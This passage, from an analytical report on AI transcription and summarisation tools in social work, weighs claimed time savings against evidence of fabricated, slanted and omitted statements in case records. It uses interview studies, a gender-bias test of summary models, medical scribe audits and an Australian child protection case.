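Swindon's 1.5 hours may already include a read-through, because few social workers would submit a draft unread. If so, checking the draft from memory adds no time, and the saving stays at 150 minutes. The 1.5 hours are much less likely to include a line-by-line comparison with the transcript.

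Counting the time needed to read the full record against a recording tool is harsh, since an assessor ought to read the record anyway, but it is fair when the software was meant to save that reading. Owen would need about 95 minutes to read the 19,000 words of notes on the Whitlocks, and 4 minutes to read an 800-word summary. If he then checks the summary against the whole file for omissions, he takes about 99 minutes, which is longer than reading the file alone. A summary therefore saves him time only if he accepts some risk of omissions, and a council that advertises the saving has accepted that risk for his clients.

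Parker reports that some social workers check for a few minutes and others for hours. Someone who checks for two and a half hours has saved no time, even on Swindon's figures. Because checking time varies so much, a single percentage isn't much use to a manager planning workloads. According to Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*, the Institute similarly wants studies of public-sector AI in general to give ranges and to track error rates as well as time.

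### Who benefits from the saved time?

Some of the time saved was unpaid overtime. Before it bought Magic Notes, Dumfries and Galloway studied how its children and families staff spent their time and found that they worked an average of nine hours a week beyond their contracts. Saving the nine hours that the adult protection team reported would only bring them back to their contracted hours. That is a good reason to buy the tool even if clients get no more time. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute who spoke at the same webinar, had interviewed social workers who were working something like nine to five for the first time in years. ITPro's *How Barnsley Council is delivering better lives for workers with Microsoft Copilot* describes a social worker who said she had saved three hours. When a colleague said it was great that she could spend more time with families, she replied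 that she was spending it with her own family.

Clients may still benefit indirectly. Morgan said that paperwork is one of the main reasons people leave social work, and every departure means a handover like the one from Ruth to Owen. But pilots lasting a few months can't show whether the tools keep people in the job.

The strongest argument for recording tools is that they let social workers pay attention during the visit, which time studies don't measure. A senior social worker in Kingston told Coram that she could keep eye contact and think about what she was hearing because she no longer had to take notes. This matters for safety too, because Ruth is more likely to see the look Callum gives his mother if she isn't writing.

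The tools can make a bigger difference to staff who find writing hard. A dyslexic social worker in Swindon said that Magic Notes stopped their thoughts from getting stuck and reduced their anxiety, and a colleague with learning difficulties felt on equal terms with the rest of the team. The council also reported benefits for staff with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English. A few testimonials aren't enough to tell how common these benefits are, and an average time saving wouldn't reflect them. But the benefits could justify giving the tool to particular people even where the average saving is small. These staff may need more time or different help to check a long draft, and councils should allow for that.

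Whether staff keep the saved time depends on their managers. According to Parker, most of the social workers the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed decided for themselves how to use it, but one team leader thought targets or bigger caseloads could change that. Morgan said some other areas had already treated the freed time as a chance to give social workers more cases, which he had ruled out. If a council gives Owen three more families on the basis of Swindon's 63%, he loses the time he needs to check drafts against transcripts. Morgan planned to repeat his council's original time study after a full year of use, which would show whether staff had moved those hours from paperwork to children and their families.

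## What false or slanted statements enter the record?

The best evidence of errors in AI-drafted social work notes comes from interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute published in February 2026. In the most alarming case, a draft note referred to suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned.

### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Institute studied how social workers were using AI transcription tools and how councils were evaluating them. Oliver Bruff described the study at the CELCIS webinar on the day it came out. He and his colleagues held 39 interviews, which CASCAIDr dates to between spring and autumn 2025. Most were with social workers who had used the tools in adult or children's services, and the rest were with senior managers who buy or evaluate the tools and specialists from industry and universities. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers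 at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* slightly overstates the number of social workers, giving it as 39. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the researchers coded the interviews by theme and drew five findings.

In the case Bruff described, a social worker checking an AI-generated draft found that it had invented suicidal thoughts for a client. The social worker said the client had "at no point" talked about suicide or planned it, and that the statement could have had consequences later if it had gone into the case note. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from a Christian charity, refers to false warnings of suicidal ideation in official records, but in Bruff's case the social worker deleted the statement before it reached the council's system.

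Other errors did reach the files. One social worker had seen wrong names and somebody's remarks about their cat in a child's file because a colleague hadn't proofread the draft properly. Interviewees also found misspelt names and gibberish. According to CASCAIDr's summary of the study, the software got some words wrong because of the speaker's accent or dialect.

Some drafts contained nothing false but emphasized the wrong things. Bruff described a social worker who needed a document to cover the intense arguments between a child's parents, which were distressing the child. The document mentioned the weather and someone's pets instead. A manager reading such a note would get a misleading picture of the home, even if every sentence were accurate.

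Several social workers also disliked the language, which they found "very academic and very formal" and less person-centred than they would expect. One said the way her tool wrote about children was horrific, and she spent a lot of time rewriting it.

These interviews are good evidence that such errors happen in real casework, especially because the people reporting them mostly liked the tools. Parker calls the social workers overwhelmingly enthusiastic, and Bruff said that even the strongest supporters had come across errors. But the interviews can't show how often errors occur. Nobody counted the drafts without errors, and people remember an invented suicide risk better than a misspelt street. Interviewees could only report the errors they had noticed. Social workers who gave up on the tools because of mistakes may also be missing from the sample.

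As a hypothetical example, if 30 social workers had each checked 100 drafts, one false report of suicidal thoughts would be a rate of 1 in 3,000, and a council that produces 50,000 notes a year could expect about 17 such statements. If they had each checked 10 drafts, the rate would be 1 in 300, and the council could expect about 167. The interviews are consistent with either rate. Bruff said it was hard to quantify the errors, and Parker adds that councils have no detailed comparison of how accurate or biased the different tools are.

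The tools have probably improved since the interviews. In November 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute described newer speech recognition as far more accurate than earlier versions. Bruff made the same point but added that it depends on how you measure accuracy.

In the Institute's interviews with industry, suppliers answered that a social worker reviews and corrects every draft, but that doesn't show how many errors the drafts contain. Stephen Morgan, whose council uses Magic Notes, told the webinar that case records had become more detailed and more accurate, but he gave no error count either.

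A better argument for the tools is that notes written by social workers also contain errors. Parker accepts that AI drafts might be as good as an overstretched social worker's notes, or better. James Arrowsmith, a partner at Browne Jacobson, points out that the realistic alternative may be an exhausted social worker typing up visits in the evening. That person will forget things and muddle dates, but is probably much less likely than an AI tool to invent a suicide risk. The two kinds of notes would therefore contain different errors, even if they had the same number.

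### Types of false statement

The table uses invented examples from the Whitlock case.

| Type of error | What happened | What the draft note contains |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nobody mentioned sleep. | "Callum has trouble sleeping." |
| Wrong speaker | Joanne said, "I lost my temper with him." | "Dean said he lost his temper with Callum." |
| Lost negation | Joanne said, "He has never hit Isla." | "He has hit Isla." |
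| Wrong date or person | Isla missed a clinic appointment in March. | "Callum missed a clinic appointment in May." |
| Allegation stated as fact | Joanne said, "Mum thinks Dean's drinking again." | "Dean is drinking again." |
| Inference presented as something said | Callum did not answer a question about Dean. | "Callum said he did not want to talk about Dean." |
| Wrong tone | Callum said, "I don't like it when they shout." | "Callum presents as dysregulated in the context of parental conflict." |

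Poor sound is one cause of **fabrications**, according to Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE. In Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (2026), she explains that language models help fill gaps when the audio is unclear or contains long silences. This makes the text more plausible but fabrications more likely, so she regards the risk as part of the design. Long silences are common when a caseworker asks a frightened child a hard question.

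The closest thing to a systematic test comes from health care. Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, had her staff test AI scribes, the medical equivalent of these tools, in simulated conversations between doctors and patients. According to *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy*, a report on the audit by the Polish broadcaster TVN24, 45% of the systems added false information or suggested treatment, such as blood tests, that nobody had mentioned. Twelve of the 20 systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Some wrote that the doctor had found no masses, or that the patient was anxious, when neither had come up.

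Those results count systems, so one that invented a single blood test counts the same as one that invented something every time. The 45% therefore can't be converted into a chance of error per visit, but it does show that the problem goes well beyond one bad product. According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, Ontario officials replied that doctors must review every note and that nobody had reported harm to a patient, with about 5,000 doctors using the tools. But harm gets reported only if someone notices it and traces it to the note.

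Transcription tools are known to **attribute words to the wrong speaker**, and New York University warns its researchers about this. In casework, this error may make the wrong parent appear to have admitted an assault.

**A lost negation** can reverse a finding. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a case from Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog. A test had found "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a type of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the damage. Healthwatch also collected a note with an instruction for a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. Like the Institute's interviews, these examples include only errors that somebody caught, so they can't show how often such errors occur.

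**A wrong date** that looks harmless in a single note can distort a chronology. Suppose Isla has a fall in April and Dean leaves the house in May, but his departure is recorded as March. The chronology then wrongly places him out of the house when she was hurt. The entry looks normal, so a reader would need Joanne's original words or another dated document to find the mistake.

**Allegations stated as fact and inferences presented as speech** are harder to document than fabrications, because both the original and the altered sentence can sound reasonable. The council staff and suppliers in Lacey's briefing worried about these errors, and CASCAIDr says the Institute's report warns of distorted narratives and biased emphasis. This evidence is thinner than the evidence for fabrications, but it may understate the problem, because a social worker who reads "Dean is drinking again" may remember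 the subject coming up and move on.

In Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies*, three scholars writing about health care make an argument that helps to explain these errors. They argue that an AI scribe works less like a stenographer than like another clinician in the room, because it selects and rewords what people say and brings assumptions with it. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a second clinician could draw on her own memory of the consultation if asked why she wrote that the patient was anxious.

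**Tone** is the easiest fault to notice, but councils shouldn't let it distract them from invented facts. Morgan wants first-line managers to check that records are personal to the family and don't look as though AI wrote them. That should help Callum, who may ask to read his file as an adult and ought to find his own words there. But rewriting a note in a warmer voice leaves any invented fact in place and removes the stiff wording that might have prompted a later reader to check.

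### When the software mishears

Engineers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate. They compare the software's transcript with one that a person has typed carefully, and count the differences:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the careful transcript. At an error rate of 5%, the software's transcript of a 35-minute conversation of 5,250 words would contain about 260 errors.

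Most of those errors would do no harm. The error rate gives "um" the same weight as "never", so it is a poor guide to safety. If the software drops "never" from "He has never hit Isla" in a 250-word passage, the error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points, but the sentence becomes an accusation that a man has hit a baby. Arrowsmith rightly suggests that an AI draft may be at least 95% accurate and that the risks lie in the remaining few percent, but even 99% accuracy could be too low if the errors included a missing negation.

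An average error rate can also hide much worse results for some families. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 90 families out of 100 and 25% for the other 10. A supplier could advertise the average of 7%, even though one family in ten gets a transcript with a quarter of the words wrong.

Bruff said academic research shows that the tools can also do worse with people who have speech impediments or whose first language isn't English, but he gave no figures. *La transcription automatique en ses limites* (Guillaud, 2026) reports the view of Charlotte Blease, who studies AI in health care at Uppsala University, on medical consultations. She thinks errors are more likely when several people are present, when the patient has a complex history, or when the patient speaks little English. Many home visits meet all three conditions.

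Conversations through an interpreter are probably even harder. If Joanne spoke Polish, the recording would contain most statements twice, once in each language. Interpreters normally speak as the client, so if the interpreter said "I asked him to leave", "I" would mean Joanne. The software would have to attribute that statement to Joanne, but attribute an aside explaining that "him" meant Callum's father and not Dean to the interpreter. If it made a mistake, it could record the interpreter's explanation as Joanne's evidence.

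Before relying on a supplier's error rate, a council would want rates for its own clients, with separate figures for children, people with strong local accents or impaired speech, and interpreted visits. It could estimate these roughly by having someone type out ten minutes from each of a few dozen recordings and comparing the results with the AI transcripts. It would help to count errors in names, negations, dates and speakers separately from other errors.

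### Does the summary change with the client's gender?

Some slant shows up only across many summaries. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for it with real social care records. He asked whether a model summarises the same record differently when the client is a man rather than a woman. A fair model would meet this condition:

P(summary | record about a woman) = P(summary | same record about a man)

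In words, changing only the client's gender should leave the chance of any given summary unchanged, apart from words such as "she" and "Mr".

Rickman started with a London council's records on 3,046 older people, written between 2010 and 2020. From these he took the pen portraits, short descriptions of a person's needs that social workers write at an assessment, and kept those of 200 to 500 words. He removed duplicates and any portrait that would stop making sense with the gender changed, such as one that mentioned a mastectomy. He then had Meta's model Llama 3 correct the spelling and produce a second version of each text with the gender swapped. To check that nothing else had changed, he compared the number of sentences and words in the two versions and dropped pairs that didn't match.

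That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The clients' average age was 82.5. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. Two, Google's T5 and Meta's BART, dated from 2019 and served as a baseline. The other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024.

Rickman compared the summaries in three ways. He scored how positive or negative each sentence was, using two automatic measures. He rejected a third because it gave different scores to otherwise identical texts about men and women. He also counted words on four themes: physical health, mental health, appearance, and subjective descriptions such as "rude". He then compared the counts of individual words. Testing thousands of words will produce some differences by chance, so he accepted a difference only if it passed two statistical tests, one adjusted for the number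 of words tested.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference in themes or individual words, or in tone once the male and female versions were compared directly. Gemma's summaries differed by gender on all three measures. Its summaries of men were more negative and contained more about health.

| Words in Gemma's summaries | Versions about women | Versions about men |
|---|---|---|
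| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The figure in the last row is large because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. "Despite" usually came before a statement that a woman was managing well.

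Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same record was about a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager with one care package to allocate would probably give it to the man.

The usual difference was much smaller than in that pair. Men's summaries had about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms than women's. Rickman didn't test whether staff would make different decisions after reading the summaries, and he notes that meeting the client should correct some of the first impression. But councils allocate care by need, and even a small difference would add up if the same model summarised every older person's assessment.

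Gemma's slant came mainly from leaving things out of women's summaries. Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases, across all four models, in which the term was absent from the original record. That rate, about one in every 1,600 summaries, is reassuring but covers only diagnoses. It also comes from short typed records, so it doesn't include errors caused by background noise or by confusing one speaker with another.

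The older models also described men and women differently, sometimes in a single sentence. BART added that one woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but left this out for a man with otherwise identical notes. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for the difference to be statistically significant. Rickman points out that one such sentence could still affect the person it describes.

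It is unclear how far the results apply to the tools councils use now. Llama 3 and Gemma were small models that anyone could download, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and Rickman ran them on short texts because of the limits of his secure computer. They came out the same year and were about the same size, yet Gemma showed a clear bias and Llama 3 showed none that he could detect. A council therefore can't tell from a model's age or size whether it is biased. Llama 3 isn't free of bias in general, since Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in it when it worked from Wikipedia content. Llama 3 also wrote the cleaned texts that it later summarised, which might conceivably have made its task easier, although both versions of each record went through the same process.

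Rickman recommends similar tests for ethnicity and other legally protected characteristics, and has published his code. The method will need some changes, because swapping "Mrs" for "Mr" leaves a care record intact, but ethnicity may be tied to a client's language, religion or immigration history. Disability is harder still to swap, because it is often what the record is about. The method also leaves out families like the Whitlocks, because Rickman had to exclude every record that mentioned domestic violence.

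Parker warns that a social worker may find a persistent gender bias harder to spot than a plain mistake. Rickman could see the bias because he had both versions of a summary, but a caseworker reading about Mrs Smith doesn't see what the software would have written about Mr Smith.

### How one wrong sentence spreads

In January, Joanne makes the remark shown in the table, telling Ruth, "Mum thinks Dean's drinking again." The draft note reads "Dean is drinking again", and Ruth, who remembers the subject coming up, approves it.

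She copies the sentence into her assessment. The conference lists Dean's drinking as a risk, and the police and the health visitor receive the minutes. In her July letter the health visitor, who has never seen Dean drink, refers to "known concerns about alcohol". By September the council's file has four documents from two agencies that mention Dean's drinking. Owen's AI summary reads "Several professionals have raised concerns about Dean's alcohol use."

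All of them depend on what Joanne's mother thought. The summary is a fair account of the file, and every source link leads to a real document. Repetition also makes the statement more likely to come up when Owen searches, as it did with Joanne's claims that Dean had left. A reader who looks for agreement between agencies, which is normally good practice, will be more confident in the claim than Ruth was.

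People have always copied errors from one report to the next. AI tools make this easier because they can draft a new document from the last one without anyone retyping a sentence and questioning its source. Browne Jacobson's commentary cites an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that some staff used AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans or rewrite key documents. It also cites a West Midlands Police intelligence report, prepared before a football match, that contained an AI fabrication. Arrowsmith says the fabrication undermined the entire decision-making process.

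An error may stay in the record long after the recording that could correct it has been deleted. Lefley says some transcription tools delete the audio within 30 days as standard. She imagines a care case in which the council relies on a record of a parent's suicidal thoughts and the parent answers, "I didn't say that." Without the recording, the court can't easily tell whether the software invented the statement, and a parent who did say it can falsely blame the software. In the Whitlock case, the council would have deleted the January recording by the end of February, months before Owen had any reason to ask for it.

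Clients may be the only people who can recognise a false statement, and they often see it late or never. Healthwatch England warned that errors may stay in patients' records if patients don't catch them. Dean might first see the statement about his drinking in the papers for the October review. If he objects and the council corrects Ruth's note, the old sentence will still be in the assessment, the minutes, the health visitor's letter and any copies the police kept. The next AI summary will draw on the corrected note as well as the three documents that contradict it.

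## How does critical information go missing?

A true and important fact can fail to reach anyone making a decision just as easily as a guess about Dean's drinking reached four documents by September. Some facts are lost before any software runs, and others when a caseworker skims the finished summary, so better software would prevent only part of the loss.

### Seven ways to lose a fact

On her April visit, Ruth asks Callum whether Dean has been round. He looks at the door and picks at his sleeve. The recording contains only her question, ten seconds of kitchen noise and her next question, so the draft note may leave out the exchange. In a newspaper column that Verkkouutiset reported, Katri Ylönen, a Finnish lecturer in social services, warns that the next worker may then not realise how serious a client's situation is. She adds that caseworkers can't always put what they see into words during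 the visit, because many observations only make sense afterwards. Ruth also can't say "Callum looks frightened" with his mother in the room, so she has to add it later to a draft that already looks finished.

In March, Joanne's mother mentions that she has started working Saturday nights. The safety plan depends on her being at the house at weekends, so the children have lost their protection for one night a week. Nobody mentions her shifts again, but thirty notes discuss Callum's reading. A summary of the file's main themes would cover the reading and leave out the shifts. Repetition is a poor guide to importance. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared the notes from hospital stays with doctors' summaries and found that how often a sentence recurred in the notes was barely better than chance at predicting whether the summary included its content.

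Other facts matter only in combination. Isla misses a clinic appointment in March, the house has no nappies in April, and in May she has a rash that nobody has treated. Joanne has a reasonable explanation each time. Together these events might point to neglect, but a tool that assesses each one separately can drop them all as trivial. It can also hide the pattern with a vague summary such as "There have been some missed appointments", which leaves out the dates and any sign that things are getting worse.

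A fact recorded years ago can still affect a child's safety. When Callum was two, a court barred his father from contacting him. His father has obeyed the order, so nobody has had a reason to write about it since. If Owen asks for a summary of the past twelve months, it won't mention the order. When Callum changes school, nobody warns the new staff, and they let his father collect him.

Sometimes the missing information is in a different file. A social worker in another county recorded that Dean had broken the wrist of a former partner's daughter. Owen's tool searches Callum's file and reports, correctly, that it contains no record of Dean injuring a child. Owen could easily read that as evidence that Dean has never injured one. Linking files would help, but a council's software usually can't open another council's records, and a caseworker needs a lawful reason to look through a relative's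 file. The crucial page may also be in Callum's own file, in a police attachment that the software never read.

When two sources disagree, a summary may keep only one of them. The family doctor writes that Callum's bruise could fit a fall, and the hospital paediatrician writes that it looks like a grip mark. A summary that says "Medical evidence is consistent with a fall" can be traced to the family doctor's letter, but it omits the opinion that would worry Owen most. "The cause of the bruise is unclear" would be fairer but not much more useful, because Owen still wouldn't learn that a specialist suspected an assault.

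Finally, a summary can mention a serious event in words that make it sound minor. Rickman's paired summaries of care records, which he used to test for gender bias, contain several examples. In one pair, Gemma wrote that a man had received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, but that a woman with the same record had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man's summary mentioned a serious fall and a broken neck bone, while the woman's referred to her "current situation and her healthcare needs". The records were short, so their length doesn't explain the vague wording, and the man's version shows that the model could keep the diagnosis.

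### The doll in the Victorian court report

The best-documented case of softening in child protection comes from Victoria, Australia, and is described in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), a report by the state's information commissioner (OVIC). A young child's parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had already removed the child under interim orders, and a child protection worker was writing the report that would help the court decide what to do next.

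One part of the report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later part presented the same doll as a family strength, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The report also referred to sexually violent behaviour as "alleged misconduct".

The worker admitted using ChatGPT on the report. They said they used it to save time and make their work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs, and that they checked its output. The team manager signed the report, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a lawyer for the department noticed the odd language and the weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision by the department or the court.

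Nobody knows exactly how the doll came to be described as a strength, because the department couldn't see what the worker had typed into ChatGPT. Reports of this kind have to cover the family's strengths and protective factors. ChatGPT may have used a toy mentioned in its input to fill the section on strengths.

This omission was unusual because the report mentioned the doll twice, so it would have passed a check for any mention of it. But the passage on strengths left out why child protection staff had recorded the doll. A reader who turned straight to that passage would have learned that the parents bought suitable toys.

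The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year, and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. One document praised a mother's "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing". According to the reviewers, none of the other cases had the same potential to affect the risk assessment, and OVIC agreed after reading nine samples. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice in the unit, and sometimes disagreed with each other. ChatGPT use in the 100 cases is therefore only suspected, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

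OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026. The worker had used a general chatbot in 2023 without specific training or rules, so the case is weak evidence of how often a product designed for social work would make the same mistake today. It does show that a worker and a manager can both fail to notice when an account understates sexual harm.

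### How often do summaries leave something out?

No published study appears to give an omission rate for AI summaries of social work files. Rickman's study comes closest, but he compared versions of the same record and did not count everything the summaries left out. Contributors to Lacey's briefing wanted councils to monitor critical omissions specifically, which suggests many don't yet.

Health care has better figures. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked notes that language models had written from consultations. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and an older model on 100 hospital visits. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial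 recording tools, mostly in August 2026. Lin and colleagues' study is the closest to Owen's situation, because each summary had to cover all the notes from a hospital stay, about 580 sentences on average.

| Study | What the AI summarised | Who decided what belonged in the summary | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Consultations, in 18 experimental set-ups | Doctors, sentence by sentence | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
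| Williams and colleagues | Emergency visits, using GPT-4 | Reviewers who compared the summary with the doctor's note | 47% of summaries |
| Fox and colleagues | Consultations, using three commercial tools | AI models, with doctors checking samples | 15.4% of notes |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital stays, using Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two clinicians, who judged a shortlist made by software | 24 of 25 summaries |

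These results are more similar than they look, because the studies counted different things. If a consultation had 100 sentences, each with a 3.45% chance of being wrongly omitted, the note would leave out three or four of them on average, and about 97% of notes would leave out at least one. A supplier could therefore accurately advertise an omission rate of 3.45%, and a critic could accurately reply that nearly every note is incomplete.

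The strictness of the reviewers matters even more. Fox and colleagues had one AI model, Claude Opus 5, search the notes for possible errors of all kinds. That model and a second one, GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each suspected error. On a sample of the notes, the models confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under the strict instruction and 79% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. A doctor on the team reviewed nine suspected errors that the strict review had rejected and judged all nine genuine, so the 15.4% is probably too low. The lead author works for the AI company Composo, but the study didn't test any of its authors' products, and they published their instructions so that others can repeat it.

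Lin and colleagues trained software on hospital notes and the summaries that doctors had written from them, so that it could estimate how likely a doctor would be to include each sentence in a summary. For each of 25 new hospital stays, the software picked the 100 most likely sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked which of these were missing from the summary it had written. Two clinicians then judged the ten highest-ranked omissions.

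Of the ten possible omissions shown for each summary, at least one clinician considered an average of 5.6 meaningful, but both agreed on only 2.8. The clinicians therefore disagreed on about half of the facts that at least one of them thought should have been included. The true number of omissions could be higher, since the clinicians saw only ten candidates per summary. It could also be lower, because the researchers didn't mix in sentences that were safe to leave out to test whether the clinicians were too ready to say yes.

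The number of omissions found also depended on how candidates were shortlisted. When GPT-5-mini chose the candidates from the same 25 stays, both clinicians confirmed an omission in only 12 of the summaries. A council that tests a tool with a poor method for finding omissions will get a falsely reassuring result. Lin and colleagues' method did better, but if a council copied it using old summaries that habitually left out details such as a grandmother's shift pattern, the software would learn that shift patterns don't belong in summaries.

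Most omissions in these studies would be harmless, and Williams and colleagues found that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. But a low average can still include a serious omission, because one fact in a file can matter far more than the rest. Medical studies seldom look for those facts. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

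GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have also been succeeded by newer models, which may leave out less. The commercial tools that Fox and colleagues tested are recent, but they worked from single consultations. None of these studies shows how well the latest models summarise a family's file covering several years.

### Why can't the tool check its own summary?

If Owen asks the tool, "Have you left out anything important?", its answer is a weak check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test called AbsenceBench, in which language models received an original document and an edited copy. The models scored 86% to 99.5% at spotting added text, on a measure that combines recall and precision. Their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to spot deletions, even though they had both versions. The AbsenceBench researchers attribute this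 to the way these models relate pieces of text to each other, since a gap contains no text to relate to.

Fox and colleagues found the same weakness in AI models that check medical notes. They made copies of complete notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered. They then tested whether a model, given the transcript, would score the flawed copy lower than the complete note. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across eight versions of the check, the models were right 79% to 94% of the time for added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the time for missing ones.

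Rewording the question didn't solve the problem, but it helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. Councils could also use this method in audits. However, even the better of two versions caught only 37% of the notes with omissions. For Owen's summary, a model would have to list the facts from the whole file, and it could leave out the grandmother's shifts for the same reasons as before.

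### How small losses add up

Suppose that Callum tells Ruth something important, and that Owen will need to know it at the October conference. It has to survive four steps. The software has to transcribe it correctly, the draft note has to include it, the summary of the file has to keep it, and Owen has to notice it when he reads. Assume that the chances are 98%, 95%, 90% and 90%, and that each step is independent of the others:

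0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.75

Although each step looks quite reliable, the fact has a one in four chance of never reaching the decision. The percentages are invented, but they show where improvements would help most. Perfect transcription would raise the fact's chance of reaching the decision from 75% to only 77%, while raising the file summary from 90% to 98% would bring it to 82%. On these assumptions, a council should care more about the summary than about the accurate transcripts that suppliers like to advertise.

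A pattern that depends on several facts is much more likely to be missed than a single fact. If Owen needs three separate facts to recognise that Isla may be neglected, and each has a 75% chance of reaching him, he gets all three only about 42% of the time. He may still suspect neglect from two of them, but the evidence will look weaker than it is.

Repetition in the record gives only limited protection against missed information. Fox and colleagues found that about half of the critical facts in the medical notes they studied appeared in more than one place. If Callum says the same thing on two visits, the chance that at least one case note records it is over 99%. But the overall chance that the information gets through only rises to about 81%, because Owen still depends on one file summary and one reading.

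The steps probably aren't independent either. A remark about breakfast is easy to overlook in a draft note, in a file summary and on the page, while a broken arm is hard to miss anywhere. Suppose half the important facts are obvious and are lost only through transcription errors. If the average at each step stays the same, the subtle half must survive the three steps after transcription 90%, 80% and 80% of the time. The overall average is 77%, slightly better than before, but a subtle fact reaches Owen only 56% of the time. A council that tested its tools mainly on obvious facts, such as broken arms, would not detect how many subtle ones were lost.

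### Do people miss less without AI?

Clinicians also leave out information when they write notes themselves. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered. In the British notes, they found 574 missing facts, or about 11 per note. Many of these facts may not have belonged in the notes, since a good note can be short. The 15.4% figure is based on a different standard, so comparing the two can't show whether the AI tools or the clinicians left out more.

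Direct comparisons of AI and human summaries have produced mixed results. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used 70 simulated patient records from general practice. Clinicians rated the AI summary higher in 25 cases and the clinician's summary as good or better in the other 45. Among those 25, they praised the AI for not omitting important information, and one of the clinicians' summaries had a significant omission.

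*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* compares AI notes with those that emergency doctors write when they hand over a patient, which is closer to Ruth's handover to Owen. The doctors' notes scored an average of 4.16 out of 5 for completeness and the AI notes 4.00. However, 8% of the completeness ratings for AI notes were only 2 out of 5, compared with 2% for the doctors' notes, and a few very incomplete notes may do more harm than a slightly lower average. The gap in average scores was larger for patient safety, where the doctors' notes scored 4.50 and the AI notes 4.06.

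For Owen, the comparison depends on what he would do without a summary. If Ruth, writing by hand, records 90% of the facts that matter, Owen would have to find at least 84% of those in the file to match the 75% from the AI example. He might manage that if he read all eight months. If he had time for only the last two, and the important facts were spread evenly, he would find at most a quarter of them. An imperfect summary would be far better than that. It would be worse only if it replaced a careful reading he would otherwise have done.

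Reviews of child deaths show how serious these failures can be even without AI. The 2022 national review of the murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes and Star Hobson and the 2025 review of the murder of Sara Sharif covered cases in England where professionals held important information about the children but did not put it together. Rickman notes similar failures in adult care, where records can span decades and workers have been unaware of important details in them.

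These reviews are strong evidence that current practice shouldn't be treated as safe, but they can't show how often caseworkers miss information. Reviewers study cases in which a child has died or suffered serious harm, not those in which a caseworker remembers an old police report and prevents an assault. It would therefore be wrong to compare a tool's performance on an ordinary sample of files with the human failures in these reviews.

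An AI search might have brought the information together if the facts were in records that the tool could open and someone had asked a suitable question. It would not have helped if one agency had never shared its information, or if a professional had already read the information and explained it away. For example, finding the health visitor's letter faster would not help if Owen read it and believed Joanne when she said that Dean was only dropping off a pushchair.

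A fair test would give caseworkers the file as it stood on the day of an important decision. Without being told the outcome, they would decide what to do next. Some would use the search tool and others would have only the file, with the same amount of time. The test would also need files from children who came to no harm, because a tool that makes every family look dangerous would appear to succeed on the fatal cases. The researchers would count how many caseworkers found the critical information, how many changed their decision because of it, and how many wrongly became alarmed about the other families.

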